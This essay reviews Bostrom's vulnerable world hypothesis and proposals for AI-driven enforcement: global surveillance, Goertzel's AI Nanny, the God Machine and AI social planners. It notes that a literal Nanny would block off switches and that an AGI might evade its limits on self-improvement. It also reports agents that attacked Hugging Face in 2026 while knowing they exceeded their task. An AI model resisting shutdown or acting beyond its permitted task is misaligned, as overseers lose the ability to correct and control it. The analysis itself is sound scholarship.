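Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn one to luck. Humanity cannot put a ball back, because it has no way to uninvent a technology.

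His main example changes one fact about physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could make one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could collect all the world's glass, metal and batteries, and physics students would keep rediscovering how to do it. Most people would never use it, but hundreds might, and each could destroy a city.

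The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake;
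- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". They might act from ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity, and the threat of punishment does not deter them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

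A weapon that is harder to make can still create the same problem if it does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions after a single release, only one team anywhere would need to succeed to cause those deaths.

### Which vulnerabilities surveillance could address

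Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance is central to only one of them.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Likely use of surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | Individuals gain the means of mass destruction | Police could intercept them |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful states gain a strong incentive to attack | Unclear, and possibly harmful |
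| 2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Usually small, since governments can penalise polluters later |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A technology carries a hidden danger | Little, since nobody intends harm |

International agreements mostly concern Type 2a vulnerabilities, where surveillance of citizens is least promising. Bostrom grants that surveillance might make arms-reduction treaties easier to verify. But he finds it equally plausible that stronger domestic control would worsen conflict between states if they still lacked a reliable way to settle disputes. The bloodiest wars depended on modern governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

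A surveillance system run by a government would also fail to expose that government's own violations. The scientists in a secret weapons laboratory might be under constant observation, but the alarms would go to the government that employs them. A Soviet-run system, for example, would not have exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation.

A treaty could still require each government to monitor its own people. If one person with a germ could kill billions, a country that did not watch its population would endanger every other country. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Governments would have to decide what to do about states that refused to monitor their people. Foreign inspectors would also have to confirm that the monitoring worked and that nobody was exempt.

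Bostrom's summary for policymakers says that a general defence against Type 1 technologies would require worldwide surveillance. He concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason in favour of surveillance and stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He acknowledges that the reasons against are weighty but says very little about them, and he gives no overall verdict, although people often read him as recommending worldwide surveillance.

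### The High-tech Panopticon

A panopticon is a prison designed so that one guard can watch any inmate. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon extends the idea to everyone on Earth:

1. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The name is deliberately Orwellian. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own.
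2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound.
3. AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
4. If the activity looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

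Software would blur intimate parts of the body. It could also hide faces and name tags until investigators needed them. Both people and software would check whether the officers were abusing the system. Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would capture what he typed and what appeared on his screen.

The system would work better against some weapons than others. Bostrom says that its effectiveness depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from activities that nobody wants to ban. Someone growing a dangerous microbe might look much like someone brewing beer. If the final assembly takes ten minutes and the police are twenty minutes away, they would arrive too late even if the AI recognised the assembly immediately. The AI would have to react to earlier and more ambiguous steps, such as buying the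 ingredients, or the system would have to intervene without waiting for the police.

Step 4 would also need a lot of people. If the AI flagged each wearer once a week on average and an officer spent five minutes on each case, monitoring 8.2 billion people would take about 17 million officers working forty hours a week. Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could share the work. The system would send an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen people, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten voted for further investigation.

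The outcome of this vote would depend heavily on how nervous the viewers were. If each viewer had an independent 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, about 3% of innocent recordings would reach the authorities. If the chance rose to 10%, which is easy to imagine after a terrorist attack, about 55% would.

Bostrom expects a system for continuously monitoring a whole population to take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This would shorten the response time, but any later government could also use the system as a means of control. It would also be hard to know whether a system that had never run at full scale would work when turned on.

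### What it would cost

Bostrom says the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world GDP. In 2019, when he published the paper, world GDP per head was about $11,400 at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost about 1.2%. His claim holds if GDP is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries (purchasing-power parity), which puts the cost at about 0.8%.

Since then, the world economy has grown and prices have risen. Monitoring 8.2 billion people at $140 each would cost $1.15 trillion. That is just under 1% of 2025 world GDP at market exchange rates (about $117 trillion) and under 0.6% at purchasing-power parity (over $200 trillion). Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity is better for officers' wages. The claim is roughly right today on either measure,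 if $140 is enough.

Bostrom offers $140 per person per year as an example of what the price might fall to, without estimating the cost of each part. That is 1.6 cents an hour to cover the tag, the network, the AI, the officers and the police. Video at a modest one megabit per second takes up 3.9 terabytes a year. If storage cost $20 a terabyte, keeping a year of recordings would use $79 of the $140. Keeping only the last week would cost about $1.50, but investigators could not check what a suspect did before then.

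The cost as a share of national income would also vary widely between countries. Where GDP per head is $1,000, it would be 14%, so richer countries would have to pay for the system. They might well agree, since a gap in surveillance anywhere would endanger them too.

Bostrom adds that the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But his argument from the hypothesis supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as mass murder. To get those savings, governments would also have to use the system against theft and tax evasion, which would make it much more intrusive than the original danger required.

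### False alarms and missed plotters

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Take exactly one in a million, which gives 8,200 potential plotters among 8.2 billion people. Let $s$ be the sensitivity of a screening test, the share of plotters it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags. If $\pi$ is the share of plotters in the population, the number of innocent people flagged for each plotter is

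$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s}.$$

With a sensitivity of 99%, a single screening would flag about 8,100 plotters and miss 82. The number of innocent people depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1,010 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 101 |
| 0.001% | 82,000 | 10 |

Bostrom imagines that after attacks destroy a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions a policy of detaining anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack. Meeting either standard would require a false-positive rate near 0.01%. At 0.1%, a flagged person would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a plotter, and detaining everyone flagged would add 8.2 million people to the roughly 11 million now in prison worldwide.

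The panopticon would screen people continuously, which is much harder than screening them once. If it made one independent judgement about each person every day, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 31% of innocent people within a year, or 2.5 billion. To keep the yearly figure down to 0.01%, it would need a daily false-positive rate of about one in 3.7 million. Real errors would not be independent, since the same farmer might set off an alarm every time he handled fertiliser. The false alarms would therefore affect fewer people, but those people would suffer more because they would be flagged repeatedly.

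A second check would help a great deal. Suppose officers review everyone flagged in the single screening at 0.1%, recognise 95% of the plotters and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent. That would leave about 7,700 plotters and 82,000 innocent people, or fewer than eleven innocent people for each plotter. This assumes that the officers and the AI make different mistakes, but an officer who trusts the AI, or who sees only the moments it selected, will tend to repeat its errors.

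Bostrom also suggests milder responses than prison. The government could bar suspects from buying certain equipment, or require only people on a list of "heightened concern" to wear the tags. Tags for 8.2 million people would cost $1.15 billion a year at his price. An unnecessary tag harms an innocent person much less than prison does, so governments could tolerate more false alarms and miss fewer plotters. But anyone the first screening missed would go unwatched.

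The review would raise the number of missed plotters from 82 to about 490. If each of them destroyed a city of a million people, the attacks would kill about 6% of humanity, which is still below Bostrom's threshold of 15%. If each could instead release a germ that killed billions, missing even one would mean the system had failed. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,200 plotters, it could miss no more than about one in 800,000. Surveillance with ordinary human and machine errors might therefore contain a weapon that destroys cities, but not one that can end civilisation in a single use.

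### What AI surveillance can do now

Face recognition is the most mature part of such a system. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist and at the recommended setting, the system recognised 89% of the listed people who walked past and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The police later reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. They could not count the wanted people the cameras failed to recognise.

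These results are impressive, but the task was much easier because the police already had photographs of the people they wanted. A plotter with no record would not be on any list, so the panopticon would have to infer people's intentions from their behavior.

Video analysis is much less reliable. France tried it around the 2024 Paris Olympics, and an official evaluation committee reported mixed results early in 2025. Software designed to detect abandoned objects on the railways raised 270 alerts, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful to staff. Suspicious hand movements would probably be harder to detect, because they are far harder to define than an abandoned bag.

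Human review does not always prevent an AI's mistakes from causing harm. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's crisp packet for a weapon. Security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not see the cancellation and reported the matter. Armed police then handcuffed the boy. The AI and the reviewers did roughly what Bostrom's design expects of them, and the failure was in communicating the reviewers' decision.

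Text now reveals more than video does about who people are. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models could link anonymous online accounts to the same person's other accounts. At best, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. A government could use such tools to investigate anonymous threats without giving anyone a tag, although most people who write violent things online never act on them.

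Automatic redaction might stop a bored officer from recognising someone in the footage, but it would be little protection from anyone who wanted to identify them. Blurring a face leaves the person's voice, clothes, home and daily route, any of which may identify them. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Blurring also has to work in every frame. If software hides a face correctly in 99.9% of frames and saves one frame a second, an hour of video will still contain three or four clear pictures of the face.

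Nobody has measured how well AI detects people preparing mass destruction, and doing so would be hard. Developers could measure false alarms accurately because innocent behaviour is plentiful, but they would have few real plots to test on. If a system detected all ten plots in a test, its developers could be 95% confident only that it would miss fewer than 26% of similar plots. Actors could stage thousands more, but these might not resemble real plots, because real plotters would study the system and try to look ordinary. A test of this kind could not come close to showing that a system meets the one-in-800,000 standard.

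### Alternatives to watching everyone

Controlling materials and equipment would be much less intrusive than watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine. Governments could also vet staff in certain laboratories and license amateur biologists. If 100,000 people had access to a dangerous technique, and plotters were as rare among them as in the general population, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the group included a plotter. Screening the group with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 100 innocent people, instead of the 8.2 million flagged by screening everyone. Plotters might seek out such jobs, but employers could properly investigate the 100 people flagged.

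These controls work while the technique remains difficult. Bostrom expects some techniques to become easier, and controls on equipment are useless if the ingredients are glass and metal. He considers targeted measures a good place to start, but partial and perhaps temporary protection.

Society could also try to identify "black ball" technologies before anyone invents them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković criticises Bostrom for treating invention as essentially random. He wants researchers to map how technologies depend on one another, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and to find the dangerous branches in advance. He argues that the map need not include every detail, just as a car mechanic can work knowing only what each group of engine parts does and which groups tend to fail.

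The mechanic has the advantage of working on machines that already exist and have failed many times before. Ćirković acknowledges that mapping future technology may look impossibly complex, but replies that people have often been wrong about what was impossible. That is a reason to try, but not to rely on success. A good map would also show plotters where to look. In Bostrom's story, Szilard faced this problem because he could not persuade other physicists to keep the secret without explaining it.

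### Whether surveillance could make things worse

Ćirković also points out that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and suggests that repression creates some of its members. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. If surveillance led to totalitarianism, it might radicalise more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance. Ćirković would therefore put more effort into resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have harmed.

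A novel is not evidence of how large this effect would be, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to cancel the panopticon's benefit. If the panopticon stopped 99% of plotters, the number of plotters would have to grow a hundredfold before as many escaped as would have without it. If it stopped only half, the number would only have to double. The objection is therefore most serious for a system that is oppressive but not very effective, which existing technology seems more likely to produce than a nearly perfect one. If a single plotter could carry out an attack with a germ, even a small increase in plotters could matter.

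Bostrom doubts that shrinking the residual would help much, and estimates that halving it would reduce Type 1 risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would need one willing user to devastate civilisation, or a thousand, or a million. If the true number is equally likely to fall within any power of ten across a wide range, halving the residual matters only if the number lies in a band 0.3 of a power of ten wide. That band is 10% of a range of three powers and 5% of a range of six. By the same reasoning, doubling the residual would increase the risk only modestly. Ćirković offers his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, and concedes that something like the panopticon might be necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

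In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to the thinking behind the panopticon. They distinguish a threat, which is linked directly to some harm, from a risk, which concerns the conditions that make harm possible. Police who respond to a threat need a suspect, but if they try to remove the conditions for every possible catastrophe, anyone might be a suspect, and emergency measures can spread without an obvious limit. They see the vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic example so far of where uncritical thinking about security can lead.

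Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, who proposes more drastic measures only as the danger grows. But the government that wanted the new powers would usually judge the danger itself, perhaps from secret evidence. Hobson and Corry's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust claims that surveillance has become necessary, though it does not show that such a claim could never be true.

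### Collapse without a plotter

Even perfect surveillance of individuals would leave other ways for civilisation to fail. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that a society could collapse without ever drawing a black ball. As technologies accumulate, they come to depend on one another. A farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals may now need satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If a system needs all $N$ of its components, and component $i$ fails independently with probability $F_i$, the chance that the system fails is

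$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i).$$

With 100 components that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, this comes to 63%.

Most real systems have backups, and Manheim notes that engineers have made computer networks robust by design. He worries that the pursuit of efficiency removes spare capacity, and that designers prepare only for the failures they expect. He hypothesizes that if technology develops indefinitely without a strong push towards resilience, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He grants that this would be wrong if new technologies made critical systems more robust, or if hidden weaknesses became easy to find.

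Surveillance might catch a saboteur who exploited such weaknesses, but it would not remove them. It could also add to them if police forces gave up other methods because the panopticon worked so well, since a software fault could then leave the whole world unprotected at once.

Sears (2020) proposes in *Existential Security* that security policy should centre on humanity's survival. His framework includes mutual restraint and resilience as means of protection. Restraint between states suits Type 2a vulnerabilities, where surveillance of citizens helps least. It would not stop the apocalyptic residual, who want the catastrophe to happen, so protection against them would have to come from resilience.

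### Defensive technology

Resilience against a germ could come from vaccines, masks, air filters and early detection of outbreaks. If each infected person would normally infect five others, protection that blocks more than 80% of these infections brings the number below one, and the outbreak dies out. If each would infect ten others, it would have to block more than 90%. Nobody has to identify who released the germ or accuse anyone for an air filter to work, and it also works against natural diseases and laboratory accidents.

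The disagreement with Bostrom here is partly about definitions. A technology is a Type 1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely under present conditions, so an easily made germ would not qualify if good defences were already in place. Someone who expects defences to keep up is therefore denying that the world will become vulnerable in this way, rather than proposing a different remedy for the vulnerability.

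Bostrom supports developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, but thinks that some weapons, perhaps including nuclear bombs, may have no adequate defence. Even when a defence exists, deploying it takes time. A newly invented vaccine still has to reach billions of people wherever they live, while an attacker needs to release a germ only once. Faster technological progress would bring both defences and new weapons sooner.

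Defences could also make less intrusive surveillance good enough. If filters and vaccines limited each attack to 10,000 deaths, 82 missed plotters could kill at most 820,000 people. That would be a terrible toll, but only about 0.01% of the world's population, and police could reduce it further by watching the relevant laboratories and suppliers.

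## AI systems that prevent forbidden acts

In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, software raises the alarm and people decide how to respond. Other proposals automate both steps. This could help against weapons that someone can finish building before the police arrive, but it would also remove the person who might notice a false alarm.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, AI researcher Goertzel (2011) proposes a machine that would protect people from their own technology for up to 200 years. He expected a "Singularity", in which technology, especially AI, advances so fast that nobody can predict the outcome. He wanted to delay it until people knew how to make it go well.

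The Nanny would be an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world, both online and physical. It would also control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run buildings. Its designers would give it goals such as these:

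- avoid changing its own goals or quickly raising its own intelligence;
- help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
- listen to thoughtful people who believe it has misunderstood its goals;
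- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel thought that nobody could halt technological progress, that this progress would let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that human regulators would fall further behind. A superintelligence that reliably respected human values might solve the problem, but nobody knew how to build one. He believed that a Nanny would be much easier to build.

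The proposal depends on that belief. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that once a Nanny took control, it would need precisely specified goals to stop other AIs from doing the same and to avoid harming people. They find it unclear whether these goals would be any easier to define than those of an unrestricted AGI, though they say the idea "seems to have promise". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, are more pessimistic. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, they suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building "Friendly AI", an older name for AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity.

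Goertzel's own list of goals supports the pessimists. The Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of in order to avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them. It would also have to understand which technologies its designers meant it to prevent. An off switch would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals, so on a literal reading of the list, the Nanny should stop anyone from building one.

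A Nanny would barely change, so it would avoid the serious difficulty of keeping its goals intact through repeated redesigns. But stable goals are useful only if they are the right ones, and Goertzel admits that nobody could specify them perfectly. He also admits that the Nanny might misinterpret even its duty to listen to people who think it has misinterpreted something.

He also assumed that designers would explicitly write an AGI's goals into it. He conceded that turning an AGI into a Nanny might be much harder if its designers only weakly understood how it worked inside. Today's leading AI models are closer to this second case, because developers train them on examples and rewards rather than write down their goals. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 recognised that they were exceeding their task but carried on.

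The limits on self-improvement might not hold either. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI might treat such a restriction as an obstacle to its goals. Even an AGI that did not want to change itself might build a copy that was willing to change. The Nanny would have a motive to do this because it would have to recognise and stop any more advanced AI that someone developed in secret. Goertzel compares the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees, but the comparison fails if the people under supervision can build an AI more intelligent than the Nanny.

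At the end of its term, the Nanny would hand power to another AI rather than to people, and someone would have to judge whether that AI was fit to hold it. Goertzel calls the 200-year term somewhat arbitrary. If nobody had found a safe successor by then, he suggests launching the Nanny again. If someone found one after 20 years, he accepts that humanity would have to wait another 180, although his wording, "within 200 years", would allow an earlier handover. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that prevents a Singularity permanently.

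Goertzel acknowledges that installing the Nanny would take something like a world government. Either one party would impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do now. States that trusted one another enough to give a machine control of the world's robots could probably also agree on ordinary inspections. A jointly built Nanny therefore could not help rivals reach an agreement, though it might keep an existing one from collapsing.

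### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a machine that intervenes inside people's heads. They had already argued for moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical treatments to make people behave better. Like Bostrom, they worried about the few people who would use science to harm millions, and they concluded that if anyone develops a safe and effective moral enhancement, it should be compulsory.

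Even if a drug that strengthened sympathy made most people kinder, a few might still want to release a germ. The God Machine would stop them too. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe it as a computer that monitors everybody's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine changes the person's mind or erases the idea from memory within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent a greater evil. They doubt that anyone will build such a machine in the foreseeable future, and use it to ask whether people have good reasons for disliking the idea.

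The philosopher John Harris thinks they do. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), published before the God Machine appeared in print, he objected to treatments that would make immoral acts impossible. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if people cannot choose to do wrong, they do not choose to do right either, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He would rather improve people's conduct through upbringing, education and better reasoning, which he credits with much of the decline in racism over the past century.

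Persson and Savulescu reply with an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a woman thinks about poisoning a rival and decides against it because it would be wrong. The machine would have stopped her if she had decided otherwise, but it did not have to intervene. Her own reasons produced her decision, so she seems to deserve as much credit as she would without the machine. Harris compares her to someone in a locked room who does not know the door is locked but is still not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that such a person could not leave, but they say that if she decides to stay, she stays freely.

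This answers Harris for people who never trigger the machine, who would be the great majority, but not for anyone whose mind it changes, because that person's new decision does not come from their own reasons. Persson and Savulescu agree that a mechanism like this is not moral enhancement, since it takes away the ability to do wrong without strengthening the motive to do right. They still defend it, and *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their view that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom. Persson and Savulescu add that people could still learn from smaller wrongs, and they cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why knowledge of good and evil should require the torture of a child.

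Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers with cases in which someone loses an option without finding out. An official secretly cancels a man's passport, but the man never tries to travel. A dying patient hoards painkillers in case her suffering becomes unbearable, and the machine replaces them with sugar pills, which she never takes. Harris thinks both people have suffered a real loss, and he is probably right. But people have a good claim to travel, and arguably to end their own lives, whereas nobody has a claim to torture a child. The cases are therefore stronger evidence of what could go wrong if the machine forbade too many acts than of a loss in preventing acts like torture.

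Harris says that a machine able to recognise grave wrongs would have to think for itself, and could reason its way to absurd conclusions. For example, it might decide that beauty and sexual pleasure tempt people into sin, and arrange for all future children to be born blind and unable to feel desire.

Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases, but some acts would stay permanently on the forbidden list and others on the permitted list. If members were about to move one of these acts, the machine would change their minds. This would stop a future Hitler from lifting the ban on murder, but the assembly would also be unable to correct any mistake in the permanent lists.

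The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, argues that people could be unfree under the God Machine even if it intervened only when they chose to act immorally. He draws on Philip Pettit's idea that a person is free only if nobody dominates him. A slave whose master never gives him an order is still a slave, because the master could start at any time. On this view, it matters who controls the machine as well as how often it acts. Persson and Savulescu reject the comparison with slavery and instead compare the machine to law, which also restricts people who would never have broken it. Unlike a law, however, the machine would make it impossible to disobey.

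Errors would be common even if the machine were extremely accurate. Suppose it wrongly alters the thoughts of one person in a million each day. With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is 8,200 people a day, or about three million a year. The United Nations estimated that there were about 458,000 intentional killings in 2021. Even if the machine prevented all of them, it would alter the thoughts of six or seven innocent people for each life it saved. Preventing rape and torture as well would improve the ratio. But nobody could count the errors from complaints, because the people affected would not know that the machine had altered their thoughts.

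### Blocking the act or changing the wish

Suppose a technician is about to release a deadly germ. One machine could stop her by locking the valve, and another by changing her mind. Nobody dies in either case, so someone who judges the machines only by the number of deaths will see no difference between them.

The locked valve does not change her judgement. She knows that something stopped her, and if the flask really contained a vaccine, she can say so and ask someone to check. But she remains dangerous, because she may try again somewhere else. The second machine removes this danger, but it also removes her desire to object, even if it was wrong about the flask and she is the person best placed to say so.

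Telling her afterwards what the machine did would only partly solve the problem. She would probably approve, but the machine created the attitude she now judges it with, so her approval is poor evidence that it acted rightly. By contrast, someone who gives up a plan after hearing an argument can later reconsider the argument and reject it.

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that treatments aimed at people's moral emotions bypass their reasoning even when they consent. This seems too strong for some cases. A man who fears his temper and, after thinking it over, asks for a calming drug has used his reasoning to choose the treatment. But enforcement cannot depend on volunteers, since few people planning a massacre would ask for treatment.

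Changing a person's wish to commit an act is therefore morally worse than blocking the act, at least when the machine can make mistakes. If it never made mistakes, a murderer's claim to keep his own intentions would matter little compared with his victim's life. Even then, blocking would save the same victim with less intrusion, so changing the murderer's mind would be justified only where blocking was impossible. In Bostrom's example of a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, there is no equipment that a machine could lock to prevent the act. The temptation to alter people's motives would be greatest for weapons like this, which anyone could make at home.

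### Experiments with groups of people

Both methods are much more drastic than the one researchers have tested on human groups, in which an AI adjusts the conditions under which people choose. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an AI "social planner" for a game played in a network. In each round, players decided whether to give up some of their money to benefit their neighbours, and the planner recommended which links between players to make or break.

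With the planner, 208 players in 13 groups finished the game with an average cooperation rate of 77.7%, compared with 42.8% for 176 players in groups whose links stayed fixed. The planner learned to move defectors into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, where many of them began to cooperate. Earlier strategies had cut defectors off from cooperators.

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024; revised version in *Nature Communications*, 2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues gave an AI control over a shared fund. In each round, the AI divided money among the players, who could keep their share or return some of it with interest. The researchers trained neural networks to behave like human players, then trained the AI with these simulated players before it managed the fund for real people. The AI produced a larger surplus for the players than two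 simpler rules, one based on unrestricted welfare and the other on conditional cooperation. It was more generous when the fund was full, and it gave defectors less for a while rather than excluding them for good.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose that the AI pays out the whole fund each round, that returned money grows by 25%, and that three of four players return everything while the fourth returns nothing. With equal shares, each round leaves the fund at

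$$0.75\times1.25\approx 0.94$$

of its previous size, so it slowly runs out. If the AI cuts the fourth player's share to 10%, the figure becomes $0.9\times1.25\approx1.13$ and the fund grows. The fourth player now has a reason to cooperate, as long as he expects the AI to restore his share.

These results are weak evidence about coercion between states. The players volunteered, the stakes were small, and nobody's survival depended on the outcome. The software recorded every choice, so the chance of detection, $p$, was always 1 in the condition for compliance, $G \le pL$. Koster and colleagues' AI also owned the fund, in effect, and no player could seize it. Governments already have their own armies, territory and factories, and a powerful one could take what an allocator refused to give it. It could also hire experts to study the allocator and learn how to deceive it. Such a system would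 also be hard to train, because there are fewer than 200 governments to learn from and developers cannot repeat a real arms race to collect more data.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) uses a setting slightly more like international politics. Each participant is also a local pool of resources, and neighbours exchange resources with each other rather than through one central fund. The study examines whether a planner can sustain cooperation by adjusting local allocations, without directly controlling anyone's strategy. States would first have to agree to let a planner make those allocations.

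Even in McKee and colleagues' best groups, more than one choice in five was uncooperative. An agreement to ban a weapon that can kill billions would not survive that rate, though a fishery might.

### Incentives, blocked actions and altered motives

The proposals and experiments involve three degrees of control. An AI can change what an act costs or pays, make the act impossible, or change whether anyone wants to do it. The condition for compliance can include all three. If $b$ is the probability that a machine blocks an attempt, the actor complies when

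$$(1-b)G \le pL.$$

Incentives either raise the expected penalty, $pL$, or reduce the net gain from cheating, $G$, by rewarding compliance. Blocking raises $b$. Altering motives also reduces $G$, because the actor no longer values what the violation would bring.

If cheating is worth 10 and the machine blocks 90% of attempts, an expected penalty of 1 is enough to deter it. A terrorist with nothing to lose has $L=0$, so he will try unless the machine blocks every attempt ($b=1$). If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and he loses nothing by failing, 22 attempts give him a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking therefore has to be almost perfect, or someone has to catch him after the first failure.

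| Degree of control | What the system needs | If the rule forbids too much | If the rule forbids too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Reliable measurement, and something the actor values that it can give or withhold | People pay a price for harmless acts, but can still do them | People meet the target and cause the harm another way |
| Blocked actions | Early recognition of the act, and control of the equipment or the person | Harmless or urgent acts become impossible, and people know why | Anyone who finds an unlisted method can use it |
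| Altered motives | Accurate reading of intentions, and a way to change them | People stop wanting to do harmless things, perhaps without noticing | Harmful wishes that the rule leaves out remain |

Suppose a rule forbids growing a certain virus and its drafters forget to exempt vaccine research. If the penalty were a fine, a laboratory facing an epidemic could grow the virus, pay, and argue about the rule later. If a machine locked the incubators, the vaccine would be delayed, but the scientists would protest at once and officials could correct the rule. If a machine removed the scientists' wish to grow the virus, they would turn to other work, and officials might discover the mistake only after noticing that nobody was developing a vaccine.

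Changing people's motives could in principle work better than penalties or physical barriers when a rule forbids too little. A person who has come to hate the thought of killing will avoid even methods of killing that no rule mentions, whereas a fine or a lock covers only what its designers foresaw. Treaty-following agents that respected a treaty's purpose would have a similar advantage, but the God Machine would not, because it changes particular decisions rather than character.

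A rule for war would be especially hard to write. Persson and Savulescu would permanently forbid the killing of innocent people who do not consent. A soldier defending his country may have to fire on conscripts who never wanted to invade it, and the machine would have to decide whether those conscripts are innocent. If it judged them innocent, it would stop the defenders from firing. If it covered only one of the two countries, the other could invade unopposed. Rival governments would therefore have to agree on when killing is justified before either could safely let such a machine watch its soldiers.

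## How an enforcement system could become permanent

Some of the rules a machine enforces will turn out to be mistaken. People have often escaped bad rules because the governments behind them fell or their leaders died. Several writers think that AGI could remove this safeguard and produce lock-in, in which particular rulers, rules or values become very hard to change for a very long time.

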